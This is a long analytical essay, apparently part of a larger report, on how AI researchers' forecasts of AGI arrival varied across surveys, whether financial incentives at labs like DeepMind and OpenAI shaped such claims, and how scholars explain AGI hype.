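Grace and colleagues handled this better. Their invitation did not mention the subject, and they offered payment for a survey that took about 12 minutes. They also looked up the careers of 399 people who had not replied. On average, these people had more citations than those who replied (4,528 compared with 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years compared with 8.6). Grace and colleagues called such differences small, though the difference in citations seems large. But neither citations nor experience predicted the date a respondent gave, so the differences may not matter much.

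Forecasts varied far more with where respondents had studied. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave an even chance that machines would do every task within 30 years, while those with degrees from North America put the same chance at 74 years. This gap is several times the one between the AGI attendees and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and nobody has a good explanation for it.

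### Every task or every job

Most of the 2016 respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when machines could do every job better and more cheaply. Since jobs are made up of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the first group gave an even chance of machines reaching that point within 45 years, and the second group within 122 years.

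The answers differ in the same way before any curve-fitting. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of success after 40 years for tasks and 90 years for jobs. Among those who instead gave the probability of success within 20 years, the median was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for jobs.

Another change of wording had a smaller effect. Some respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others estimated the chance of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%, rather than the 50% that would have matched the first group's answer.

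The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between the estimates for tasks and jobs. Respondents in the jobs group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached "all jobs". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on later surveys, adds that only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A writer on LessWrong considered several explanations in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none completely satisfactory.

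Many respondents probably had no settled forecast. A third said that they had thought only a little or very little about the timing of such machines. More than half believed that they did not disagree much with a typical colleague, although individual answers varied enormously. A writer could truthfully quote 2061 from the survey to show that AGI was near, or 2138 to show that it was remote. Most people who report these surveys give only the earlier date.

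### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's surveys had given the public the wrong idea. In a one-question survey sent on his behalf, AAAI asked its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who replied expected it within ten years, and 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never". The respondents included Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

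Stuart Russell had answered the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had worked on Grace's survey that summer, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who gave a later date were not worried. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by that reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

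They also argued that the two surveys agreed. Half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050 or later as the year by which a human-level machine had a 50% chance of existing, so most experts could be expected to place superintelligence, a higher bar, more than 25 years away. Bostrom himself thought the survey's medians gave too little weight to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's data could not support the headline, but their own evidence of alarm was thin. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 had answered, so that could be as few as 15 people.

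In a friendly reply on 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics still differed on many details. Though he was not trying to find this out, his poll also showed that most of the fellows who replied accepted that superintelligence was possible while doubting that it was near. Three-quarters of them thought that people would build it eventually.

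### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Past predictions give another reason to distrust these dates. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of human-level AI, made since 1950 and collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. They reduced each prediction to a single year and measured how many years after the prediction that year fell.

About a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is convenient because it is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

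Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had taken a spreadsheet column to show whether an expert had made each prediction, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Brooks and Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same name, but argued that the wider conclusion still held because experts contradicted one another and many of their predictions had already failed. Psychologists have also found that people become good at judging something when they quickly learn whether they were right, and forecasters cannot get that feedback about a machine that nobody has built.

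Armstrong then redid the comparison using AI Impacts' quick, rough sorting of the predictors into groups. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. The data are sparse, but the old complaint that AI is always twenty years away seems to fit AGI researchers much better than other AI researchers. Legg is a partial exception because he has kept roughly the same predicted date as it has drawn nearer.

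AI Impacts is less pessimistic about such forecasts as a whole. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, it judges them less reliable than many other kinds of forecast but says they may still be fairly informative. It also considers them biased towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become experts and to publish.

### Did forecasts move earlier between 2012 and 2016?

Surveys did not show researchers' expected dates for human-level AI getting earlier. The most-cited AI authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom in 2013 gave a median of 2050. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2057 in 2016, after ImageNet, the Atari results and AlphaGo. These dates do not support Bart Selman's claim, in slides from about 2014, that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI "as approaching".

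The 2016 survey asked about a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people, which is harder to build than the 2013 survey's machine that does most professions as well as a typical person. AI Impacts explains that the 2016 team chose a harder definition partly because they feared that earlier respondents had imagined something fairly modest. But in 2017 Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition with a much larger group, and the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. Walsh's survey is the closest to a repeat of the 2013 question, and its median for AI experts was 11 years later. Walsh asked different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone had become more sceptical.

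To show that people have changed their minds, a survey has to question the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this with some of the people who had answered in 2016. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be due to chance.

Response rates also don't clearly show that researchers became more willing to answer. The rate was 29% among the most-cited authors in 2013, 41% among AAAI fellows in 2016, and 21% among conference authors that year. The fellows had only one question to answer, and it came from their own society. The conference authors were offered money and didn't know the survey's topic when they were invited, so their replies don't show that they were eager to discuss AGI.

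Surveys became more common and included more mainstream researchers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes serious academic interest in such forecasts as recent, although the computer scientist Donald Michie had polled researchers in 1972 and found that most thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away. Donors contributed to the new interest. Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy all supported the 2016 survey.

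Many researchers in that survey also took the danger seriously without expecting it soon. After reading a short version of Russell's argument about machines with the wrong goals, 70% said it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task would have an extremely bad effect, such as human extinction. Nobody had asked a similar group the same questions in 2010, so the surveys cannot show whether this concern was new.

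### What had happened by late 2026

The 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, so readers can check some of their judgement before 2061. The third column below gives the median answer from respondents who estimated the chance of success within ten years, by mid-2026.

| Task | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 50% | Achieved for widely spoken languages by about 2023 |
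| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 50% | Largely achieved by 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | 25% | Achieved in 2022, with ChatGPT |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | 10% | No known success |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 5% | Achieved in 2025 |
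| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals, without help | About 2060 | 5% | Partly achieved, decades early: AI had proved new theorems, often with guidance from mathematicians |

AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey began, so respondents forecast when a program could win at Go after playing only about 50,000 games, roughly as many as Lee had played. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in the three-day run that made it stronger than the version Lee faced.

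In 2023, *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, compared the 2016 forecasts with events and judged them "just right" overall. AI had learned to write school essays about four years earlier than forecast. But it still could not fold laundry as well as a shop assistant, which respondents had expected by 2022, or beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, which they had expected by 2019.

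That verdict came before the results in mathematics, where the researchers had badly underestimated AI. The median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition within ten years. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best student scored 90.

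In 2016, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected machines to be able to do mathematical research in 43 years, and every task better and more cheaply than people in 45. They seem to have assumed that a machine able to do original mathematics would be able to do nearly anything else. By late 2026, AI had outperformed the best students in the Putnam competition, but no machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents had given such a machine only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence does not show that their forecast was wrong.

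### The laboratories and the later surveys

In 2016 DeepMind's founders gave earlier dates for AGI than most researchers. Legg expected an even chance of AGI by about 2028, some 33 years before the date in Grace's survey, while Mustafa Suleyman expected it no earlier than about 2036. Some of the gap between Legg and the survey arose because he had a less demanding machine in mind. The surveyed researchers also thought AGI was possible by 2028, though less likely than Legg did, and gave at least a 10% chance of a more capable machine by then.

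For several years, most researchers did not move towards Legg's view. The date by which they gave machines an even chance of doing every task was 2060 in both the 2019 and 2022 surveys. In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the date moved to 2047 among the 1,714 who answered that question. The equivalent date for every job moved from 2164 to 2116, so the strange gap between tasks and jobs remained. Mainstream forecasts became much earlier only about seven years after the laboratories, donors and official reports had made AGI a respectable subject.

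AAAI surveyed 475 researchers for a 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites this as a reason to doubt that AGI is close. But the question was about whether scaling would work, and a researcher who expected it to fail could still expect somebody to find the missing ideas within a few years.

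## Did financial incentives shape claims about AGI?

Shane Legg, who had co-founded a company to build AGI, expected it to arrive about 33 years sooner than the typical researcher did in 2016. People who made a living from AGI may have exaggerated how near it was. Financial incentives also rewarded claims unrelated to dates, and gave some people a reason to sound more doubtful than they were.

### What money rewarded

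An investor cares about dates because money that arrives later is worth less. Suppose a stake in a company would pay V if AGI arrived in t years, the chance of this is p, and the investor wants a return of r a year. The stake is then worth roughly

p × V / (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate r of 10%, moving the expected arrival of AGI from 2061, the survey's date, to 2028, Legg's date, makes the stake about 23 times as valuable. To raise its value as much while keeping the 2061 date, a founder would have to persuade the investor that success was about 23 times as likely.

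However, investors can profit from a forecast of AGI long before anyone knows whether it was right. DeepMind's backers got their money in 2014, when Google bought the company, whose best program at the time played Atari games. The backers only needed a buyer who was at least as hopeful as they had been.

Researchers who depend on grants face the same pressure, though it builds more slowly. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that American AI researchers in the 1970s were caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". He said they had promised the Defense Department too much and felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, so they promised more.

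Donors who want to prevent disasters respond faster to dangers that seem close. Universities and think tanks also benefit when a technology seems both promising and frightening, because they sell advice and people then want more of it. Someone at a non-profit can therefore have as much reason to exaggerate as someone at a company, though they would exaggerate different claims.

A donor may also pay for urgent work without thinking AGI is near. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if a problem has to be solved early, few people will have worked on it by then, so an extra year of work helps more than it would with a later deadline. This argument is reasonable, and it means that a donor's spending is a poor guide to the donor's forecast. Observers may see researchers preparing for AGI within ten years and wrongly assume that they expect it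 that soon.

Fear of a rival can justify spending even without a forecast. By one account, Soviet officials noticed that the savings the Americans claimed for the Space Shuttle were implausible. They concluded that the Americans must have a secret use for it and built a copy to be ready. Google's purchase of DeepMind invited similar guesses because outsiders knew roughly what Google had paid but not why.

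### Reasons to sound cautious

Many researchers had a financial reason to say that AGI was far away. They believed that exaggerated promises had caused the AI winters, and that if the public expected thinking machines and did not get them, funders would abandon even work that was going well. Those who had lived through a winter had seen this happen. For them, predicting a distant date for AGI was scientifically respectable and also protected their grants.

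In 2019, one person who worked on practical uses of deep learning said that everyone sensible expected a crash but nobody knew when it would come, so professionals tried to manage expectations carefully. By this person's account, professionals knew around 2013 that deep learning was useful, the public had heard by about 2015 that it was wonderful in every way, and by 2019 some people wanted to ban it.

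Predicting that AGI would arrive soon was also a personal risk. A researcher who predicted in 2010 that it would arrive in 2025 would probably still be working when that date came, and in the meantime faced the eye-rolling that Legg described. Predicting that AGI was centuries away carried almost no risk of embarrassment.

Companies could also profit when people were not afraid of AI. When Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that nobody should worry about malevolent AI for hundreds of years, his company, Rethink Robotics, was selling robots to work beside people in factories. He had long held such views and was probably sincere. But anyone who discounts Legg's forecast because he held shares in DeepMind has the same reason to discount Brooks's.

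### What the laboratories spent on people

DeepMind's spending on staff rose quickly after the sale. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, which draws on accounts filed with the British government, puts staff and related costs at £104.7 million for 2016, more than twice the 2015 figure. That was about 50 times the £2 million DeepMind had reportedly raised in its first funding round. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had around 100 employees when Google bought it and 350 in December 2016. The 2016 costs work out to about £300,000 per employee, though they also cover travel, hardware and software, and presumably shares.

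The table also includes DeepMind's total spending, taken from City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* and, for 2017, from Business Insider. OpenAI's figures come from its tax filings, as summarised in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, staff and related costs | £44.2m | £104.7m | £200m |
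| DeepMind, all spending | £54m | £164m | £333.8m |
| OpenAI, salaries and wages | not yet operating | $6.7m | $14.6m |
| OpenAI, all spending | not yet operating | $11.2m | $28.7m |

News reports put DeepMind's 2016 loss at £94 million, £123.5 million, £126.6 million or £164 million. The £164 million figure is its total spending. The £94 million figure is probably the loss after tax, and the other two are close enough to be the same loss measured at slightly different points in the accounts.

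DeepMind could afford such losses because Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered them. All of DeepMind's £40.2 million in revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet, and its loss was less than 1% of the $19 billion Alphabet earned that year. After 2014, DeepMind therefore had to keep a few executives patient rather than excite outside investors, and those executives could judge its progress from the inside.

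OpenAI was much smaller but had to publish the salaries of its highest-paid staff. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever $1.9 million, Ian Goodfellow $808,243 and Pieter Abbeel $425,000. According to The Independent, all three sums include signing bonuses, and Goodfellow had joined only in March and Abbeel in June, while on leave from Berkeley. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who were directors, took no pay.

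Siviq, a website that compares non-profits' finances, published a copy of the filing that also lists base pay. It suggests that, beyond base pay, Sutskever received about $1 million in bonuses or similar payments, Goodfellow $600,000 and Abbeel $250,000. Together these payments were about a quarter of the $7.1 million OpenAI spent on staff, including benefits and payroll taxes. OpenAI had 52 employees during the year and spent three times as much on them as on cloud computing. Sutskever's pay fell to $748,908 in 2017, as expected if much of his first-year pay was a one-off. But the pay of John Schulman, a senior researcher, rose from $275,000 to $718,728.

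MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* attributed the salaries to a shortage of skilled people. The salaries are weak evidence about AGI, because OpenAI was competing for staff with companies that wanted the same skills for search, advertising and speech recognition. Sutskever told The New York Times that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted from OpenAI.

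If that is right, OpenAI's mission was worth a lot of money to it. Sutskever accepted a lower salary than he could have had, and the chance to work on something he cared about presumably made up some of the difference. A laboratory that can hire at a discount because of its mission has a financial reason to keep that mission exciting. But the discount depends on staff thinking that AGI is possible and worth working on, not on their thinking it is near. Sutskever himself told Musk in February 2016 that the field still lacked key ideas.

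### Professors and start-ups

Companies were competing for researchers before most of them were willing to mention AGI. In December 2012, two months after the ImageNet result, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Sutskever auctioned a company that consisted of little more than themselves. Google won with a $44 million bid. Facebook hired Yann LeCun to start its AI laboratory in December 2013, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng in May 2014. Early in 2015, Uber hired about 40 researchers and engineers from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University to work on self-driving cars.

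Investment in AI start-ups grew at the same time. CB Insights, a firm that tracks private investment, counted about $280 million in 2011 and about $2.4 billion in 2015. The increase was large, though its exact size depends on which companies count as AI companies, and founders had an incentive to use the label once it became fashionable.

Nearly all of this money paid for narrow AI. Uber wanted self-driving cars, and most start-ups sold tools for particular businesses. One participant in the later argument about AGI and funding thought that enthusiasm for deep learning had brought in a great deal of money, but that very little of it came from excitement about AGI. In this participant's view, senior people in technology had learned to think of AI as a collection of specialised programs. The dates fit this view, since a program that labelled photographs far better than its rivals was enough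 to prompt the bidding for Hinton's company, without any theory about general intelligence.

### Jessica Taylor's argument

In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, made the fullest case that money distorts forecasts. She called forecasts that AGI would arrive soon a scam, though she did not mean that everyone making them was lying. She pointed out that Bernard Madoff ran a pyramid scheme regardless of how aware he was of deceiving people, and that such schemes often work better when the people involved avoid thinking about what they are doing.

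Taylor argued that projects get more money if they promise great results soon rather than later, so people who predict early success gain staff, influence and attention whether or not they are right. She added that people who know better often keep quiet, because criticising their own field in public makes them unpopular. She also described an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years. Outsiders could not check this forecast because the organisation kept many of its reasons secret, on the grounds that publishing them would help people build AGI sooner.

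Her main historical precedent was Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, using many processors working in parallel and programs written as statements of logic. The project cost about $400 million. Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. A group of US companies set up a joint research centre in Texas, and the Defense Department started a large programme on intelligent machines, including self-driving vehicles. The Japanese project ended in 1992 with some impressive parallel computers but not the intelligence its planners had hoped for.

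Taylor compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had many more missiles than the United States, and spent accordingly. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about DeepMind. Musk told his colleagues it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for a manager, but it makes forecasts less accurate.

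The Fifth Generation precedent supports Taylor's claim that fear of a rival can bring in funding for AI even when the rival is nowhere near success. It is weaker evidence about AGI. Taylor described the project as an attempt to build AGI, which is a generous reading of a plan to make computers that could draw inferences and handle ordinary language. The project brought in money in the 1980s, but its failure became one of the stories researchers told about the dangers of promising too much, which gave the next generation a reason to be cautious.

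Taylor's evidence that critics stayed quiet came from a dispute on Twitter. Gary Marcus had claimed that Yoshua Bengio was now saying things Marcus had said since 2012, and several AI researchers objected. Taylor took their replies as a sign that the field punished open criticism. One researcher she quoted replied that she had left out some context, and she added a note to say so. He agreed with much of her argument, but said that Marcus was rather optimistic about AGI and that he himself was considerably more sceptical. Another reader thought the researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for ideas that others already held, in which case the dispute is weak evidence about forecasts.

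### Replies to Taylor

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But he knew few people who had taken their forecasts from businesses. Of the people he knew who expected AGI soon, most worked at non-profits, and many of the people Taylor was criticising were professors. He added that a claim isn't false just because a foolish person believes it.

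His main objection was that Taylor had listed the biases on only one side. He thought someone could use the same method to argue that the Democratic Party was a scam, by pointing out that many Americans vote for it because their families do or because they have seen its advertisements. That could all be true, but the argument would be worthless without asking whether the same things make people vote Republican. Taylor accepted that there was also pressure to agree with mainstream opinion, including its later dates for AGI, and said one could account for that too. She did not think she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias in the other direction.

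Others thought the bias in AI favored distant dates for AGI. One reply said that this was the dominant view in the field and that researchers associated early dates with hype. It listed public statements by Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Brooks that AGI was a long way off. The reply describes the researchers of 2010–2016 better than Taylor's essay does, although four famous people may not represent the field.

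Taylor also said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. Her argument from incentives therefore explains why people might believe those arguments if they are bad, but does not show that they are bad. One reader argued that people who did find the technical arguments convincing might say nothing, for fear of helping someone build AGI sooner, which would make the case for early AGI look weaker in public than it was. Another suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were holding back.

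The person who had described the cycle of hype in 2019 admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic effects. In this person's revised view, the people promoting AI had been right that most of the public underrated it, "whatever their incentives", though "AGI" was perhaps the wrong word for what they were describing. This is a good reason not to reject a claim just because the person making it had a financial motive. It does not show that money had no influence on what the promoters said, since a biased forecaster can still be right.

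### Did forecasts follow the money?

If money had driven forecasts, people should have given earlier dates when they were raising funds. Legg's forecast, however, predated DeepMind and stayed the same after the company raised its first money. This is strong evidence against the hypothesis in his case.

Sutskever's statements fit the hypothesis better. In a July 2017 message asking for more computers, he raised the possibility of AGI in as little as four years. Seventeen months earlier he had offered no date. His need for money may have made him more hopeful, but the message would also make sense if he asked for money because he had already become more hopeful.

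Researchers in general did not forecast earlier dates for AGI as investment grew. Investment in AI start-ups rose more than eightfold between 2011 and 2015, but the most-cited AI authors surveyed in 2013 gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, and the conference authors surveyed in 2016 gave it an even chance by 2061. Although the two surveys are not strictly comparable, they make it unlikely that the investment persuaded most researchers that AGI was about to arrive.

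The two laboratories' forecasts mostly put AGI later in public than in private, although financial incentives should also have made the public forecasts earlier. OpenAI's announcement gave no date, while Musk was privately guessing that DeepMind had more than a 10% chance of success within two or three years. Mustafa Suleyman told a London audience that general AI was decades away, a later forecast than the one Legg had been giving people who followed the subject.

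Investors and donors heard claims in private that the public did not, so a private conversation could also be a sales pitch. A fairer test is whether founders gave investors and donors their earliest predicted dates for AGI. Altman's published emails recruiting Musk contain no forecast. The passages later quoted from DeepMind's business plan call AGI the solution to society's problems but give no date. The founders seem to have sold AGI mainly by describing how important it would be.

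Published predictions tend to give earlier dates for AGI than survey answers do, as they would if financial incentives shaped them. But this difference could arise without financial incentives, because someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to publicize that view than someone who expects it in a hundred.

If financial incentives shaped forecasts of AGI, the people with the most to gain should have given the earliest dates, and this was only partly true. AGI researchers did give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and Legg's was earlier than most. But Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, gave a later date. Hinton was working for Google when he said "no sooner than 2070". LeCun and Ng ran research for two of the world's largest technology companies and were among the best-known sceptics. Musk made the earliest forecasts of all while donating to OpenAI and the Future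 of Life Institute, though he also discussed turning OpenAI into a company.

Financial incentives do not clearly explain donors' claims about AGI either. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of work on AI risk, and critics have since accused it of expecting AGI later than it should have. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion of its record, one participant recalls telling Ajeya Cotra, who had written its main forecast, "your timelines are too long". Cotra's median estimate in 2020 was around 2050, close to mainstream researchers' estimates.

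Even where people with a stake in AGI gave early dates for it, they may have expected it soon before they acquired the stake, since people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. Early forecasts and financial interests would then be correlated even if money had never influenced anyone's forecast.

### Changed minds, chosen people and chosen words

Money can change what people believe, what they are willing to say, or who gets jobs and grants, and outsiders may find these effects hard to tell apart. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within 20 years, and a new laboratory hires 30 of them and 30 of the others. A visiting journalist would find that half the staff expect AGI within 20 years, compared with a tenth of the field, although nobody has changed their mind.

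The evidence for this kind of selection is good. Legg sounded out job candidates by talking to them about AGI. Peter Thiel funded two companies that aimed to build general intelligence when few other investors would. The Future of Life Institute said it would favour research that would still apply to AI far more capable than any that existed. None of these choices required anyone to change their mind, but each gave more resources to people who already took AGI seriously, and those people then trained students, hired colleagues and spoke to reporters.

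There is also good evidence that money changed what people said. OpenAI's founders picked the figure of $1 billion to impress, and they agreed to keep sharing their research partly because it helped with recruitment. DeepMind's founders adjusted their pitch to the audience. Open Philanthropy worried that some grant winners had started to call their existing work "AI safety". In these cases, money affected which plans people described and what they called them, but it seems to have had much less effect on the dates they gave for AGI.

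The hardest question is whether money changed researchers' beliefs. A proper test would compare the same researchers' forecasts before and after they took a job at a laboratory or won a grant, and compare any change with that in similar people who did neither. Nobody did this between 2010 and 2016. Legg's case is evidence against such an effect and Sutskever's might be evidence for it, but two cases are too few to show whether it existed.

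Money may also have changed beliefs legitimately, by paying for experiments. For example, DeepMind used Google's computers to build AlphaGo. A researcher who saw AlphaGo win and decided that AGI might come sooner was responding to evidence, even though Google had paid for it.

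## How do scholars and critics explain the spread?

The simplest explanation for the growing interest in AGI is that AI improved and people noticed. Most scholars who have written about the subject since 2023 prefer other explanations. Some think that promises about AGI attracted the money and people that made those promises believable. Others point to the futurist beliefs of a few rich men, or to a close-knit community that drew in newcomers. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for who became interested first and whether that interest came before or after the technical results.

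### Results as evidence

A result should make someone expect AGI sooner only if it is likelier in a world where AGI is near than in one where AGI is far off. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, expresses this as

new odds = old odds × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if AGI is far off)

Suppose a researcher in 2011 gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, or odds of 1 to 19. If the researcher thought each of the ImageNet, Atari and AlphaGo results was twice as likely if AGI was that near as if it was not, the odds would double three times, to 8 to 19, or about 30%. This would happen even if no one had promised that AGI was coming. A colleague who thought the results equally likely either way should not have changed their estimate. Yann LeCun was probably close to this view after AlphaGo, since he thought the program used only the parts of intelligence that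 researchers already knew how to build.

Corporate spending fits this account fairly well. Companies were bidding for deep learning researchers within two months of the ImageNet result, and Google bought DeepMind within weeks of the first Atari paper. The surveys fit it badly, because researchers' median estimate of when human-level machines would arrive did not get earlier between 2013 and 2016. The results may have made AGI easier for researchers to discuss without making it seem closer.

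People can also read more into results than the results show. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) traces much of the hype about AI to researchers themselves, who often treat a benchmark score as a measure of some general ability. ImageNet, for example, tests only the categories its makers took from an existing database of English words, yet researchers treat it as a test of whether machines can recognise objects in general. Companies also had a commercial use for high scores. In 2015 Baidu was found to have cheated on ImageNet, which Thais describes as an effort to support exaggerated marketing claims.

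Thais defines hype as any claim about AI's abilities that lacks rigorous support from experiment or theory. By this demanding standard, Shane Legg's forecast for 2028 would arguably be hype, and so would Rodney Brooks's view that nobody needs to worry for hundreds of years.

### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists of expectations study how statements about a technology's future change what people do in the present. The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente worked out the main mechanism in a 1993 thesis, and he, Mads Borup and two colleagues reviewed the field in 2006. It runs roughly like this:

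1. A scientist or company promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. If enough people accept the promise, funders and competitors put it on their agendas. Something that might be possible becomes something that somebody ought to be working on.
3. The people who made the promise now have to deliver, and their rivals have to explain why they are not trying.
4. Money and staff arrive, which protects the work from demands for immediate results. Any progress supports a new and more specific promise.

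Expectations can therefore help to fulfil themselves, even when nobody lies. Barkett (2026), summarising Borup and colleagues in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, writes that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true.

OpenAI's founders, for example, responded to DeepMind's promise with one of their own, and announced a billion dollars in funding to attract the people they would need to keep it. Vicarious, the other AGI company Peter Thiel had backed, also seems to have benefited from the interest in DeepMind. In March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind, The Wall Street Journal reported that Vicarious had raised $40 million from investors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Vicarious's own results may have helped too, since it had recently announced a program that could read the distorted text websites use to keep out bots.

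The approach may also explain why Musk expected AGI so much sooner than Ilya Sutskever did in early 2016. In a 1990 study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people who built a technology were often less certain about it than committed supporters who were less directly involved. Sutskever worked on neural networks every day and could list what they lacked.

The theory doesn't explain well why people accept one promise and ignore another. In 2007, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published a book about engineering general intelligence "in the short term", and hardly anyone outside their circle responded. DeepMind made much the same promise a few years later and was worth hundreds of millions of pounds by 2014. Something else must have changed in between, and better results are an obvious candidate. The mechanism would also work the same way for a technology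 that was really coming as for one that failed to deliver what was promised, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### "Deep hype" and the companies' visions

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, extends van Lente's ideas to AGI and distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype. In ordinary hype, which is brief, investors hurry because they think an opportunity is about to close, and many are then disappointed. Deep hype can last for decades because its promises are so large and distant that nobody can check them.

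The promise of AGI persists because it is uncertain what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how much it will be worth. If a company promises a better form of insulin and the insulin does not work, it has failed, but a company that promises AGI can change the date or the definition. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that experts fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that they present as established facts. Venture capitalists profit whenever these fictions raise a start-up's value.

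Nearly all the evidence comes from after 2016, including OpenAI's 2018 charter and statements Altman made in 2025. The main exceptions are Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and Legg's 2011 forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the forecast among claims that AGI was "just around the corner", but Legg had given an even chance of AGI arriving within 17 years. His forecast is also easier to check than most promises because it included a date and a probability.

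Venture capital also explains less about these years than about later ones. Thiel's 2010 investments fit the argument well, but he had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, Google's profits funded DeepMind's research from 2014, and OpenAI started as a charity. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as "not rooted in empirical scientific progress", which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's published work on Atari and Go, and even harder with AI's later results.

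Barkett studies how companies describe the future in two essays from the autumn of 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic. He finds that each writer distances himself from prophets but then prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, mentions risks without letting them change his conclusion, and implies that the future he describes needs his company. Barkett reasons that competitors would normally try to sound different, so the similarity probably comes from their shared position.

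OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement only partly matches the confident public style that Barkett describes. The founders did suggest that the world would need "a leading research institution" like theirs, but they gave the possible damage as much weight as the benefits and did not forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The style therefore seems to have developed later. Barkett also says that his method cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

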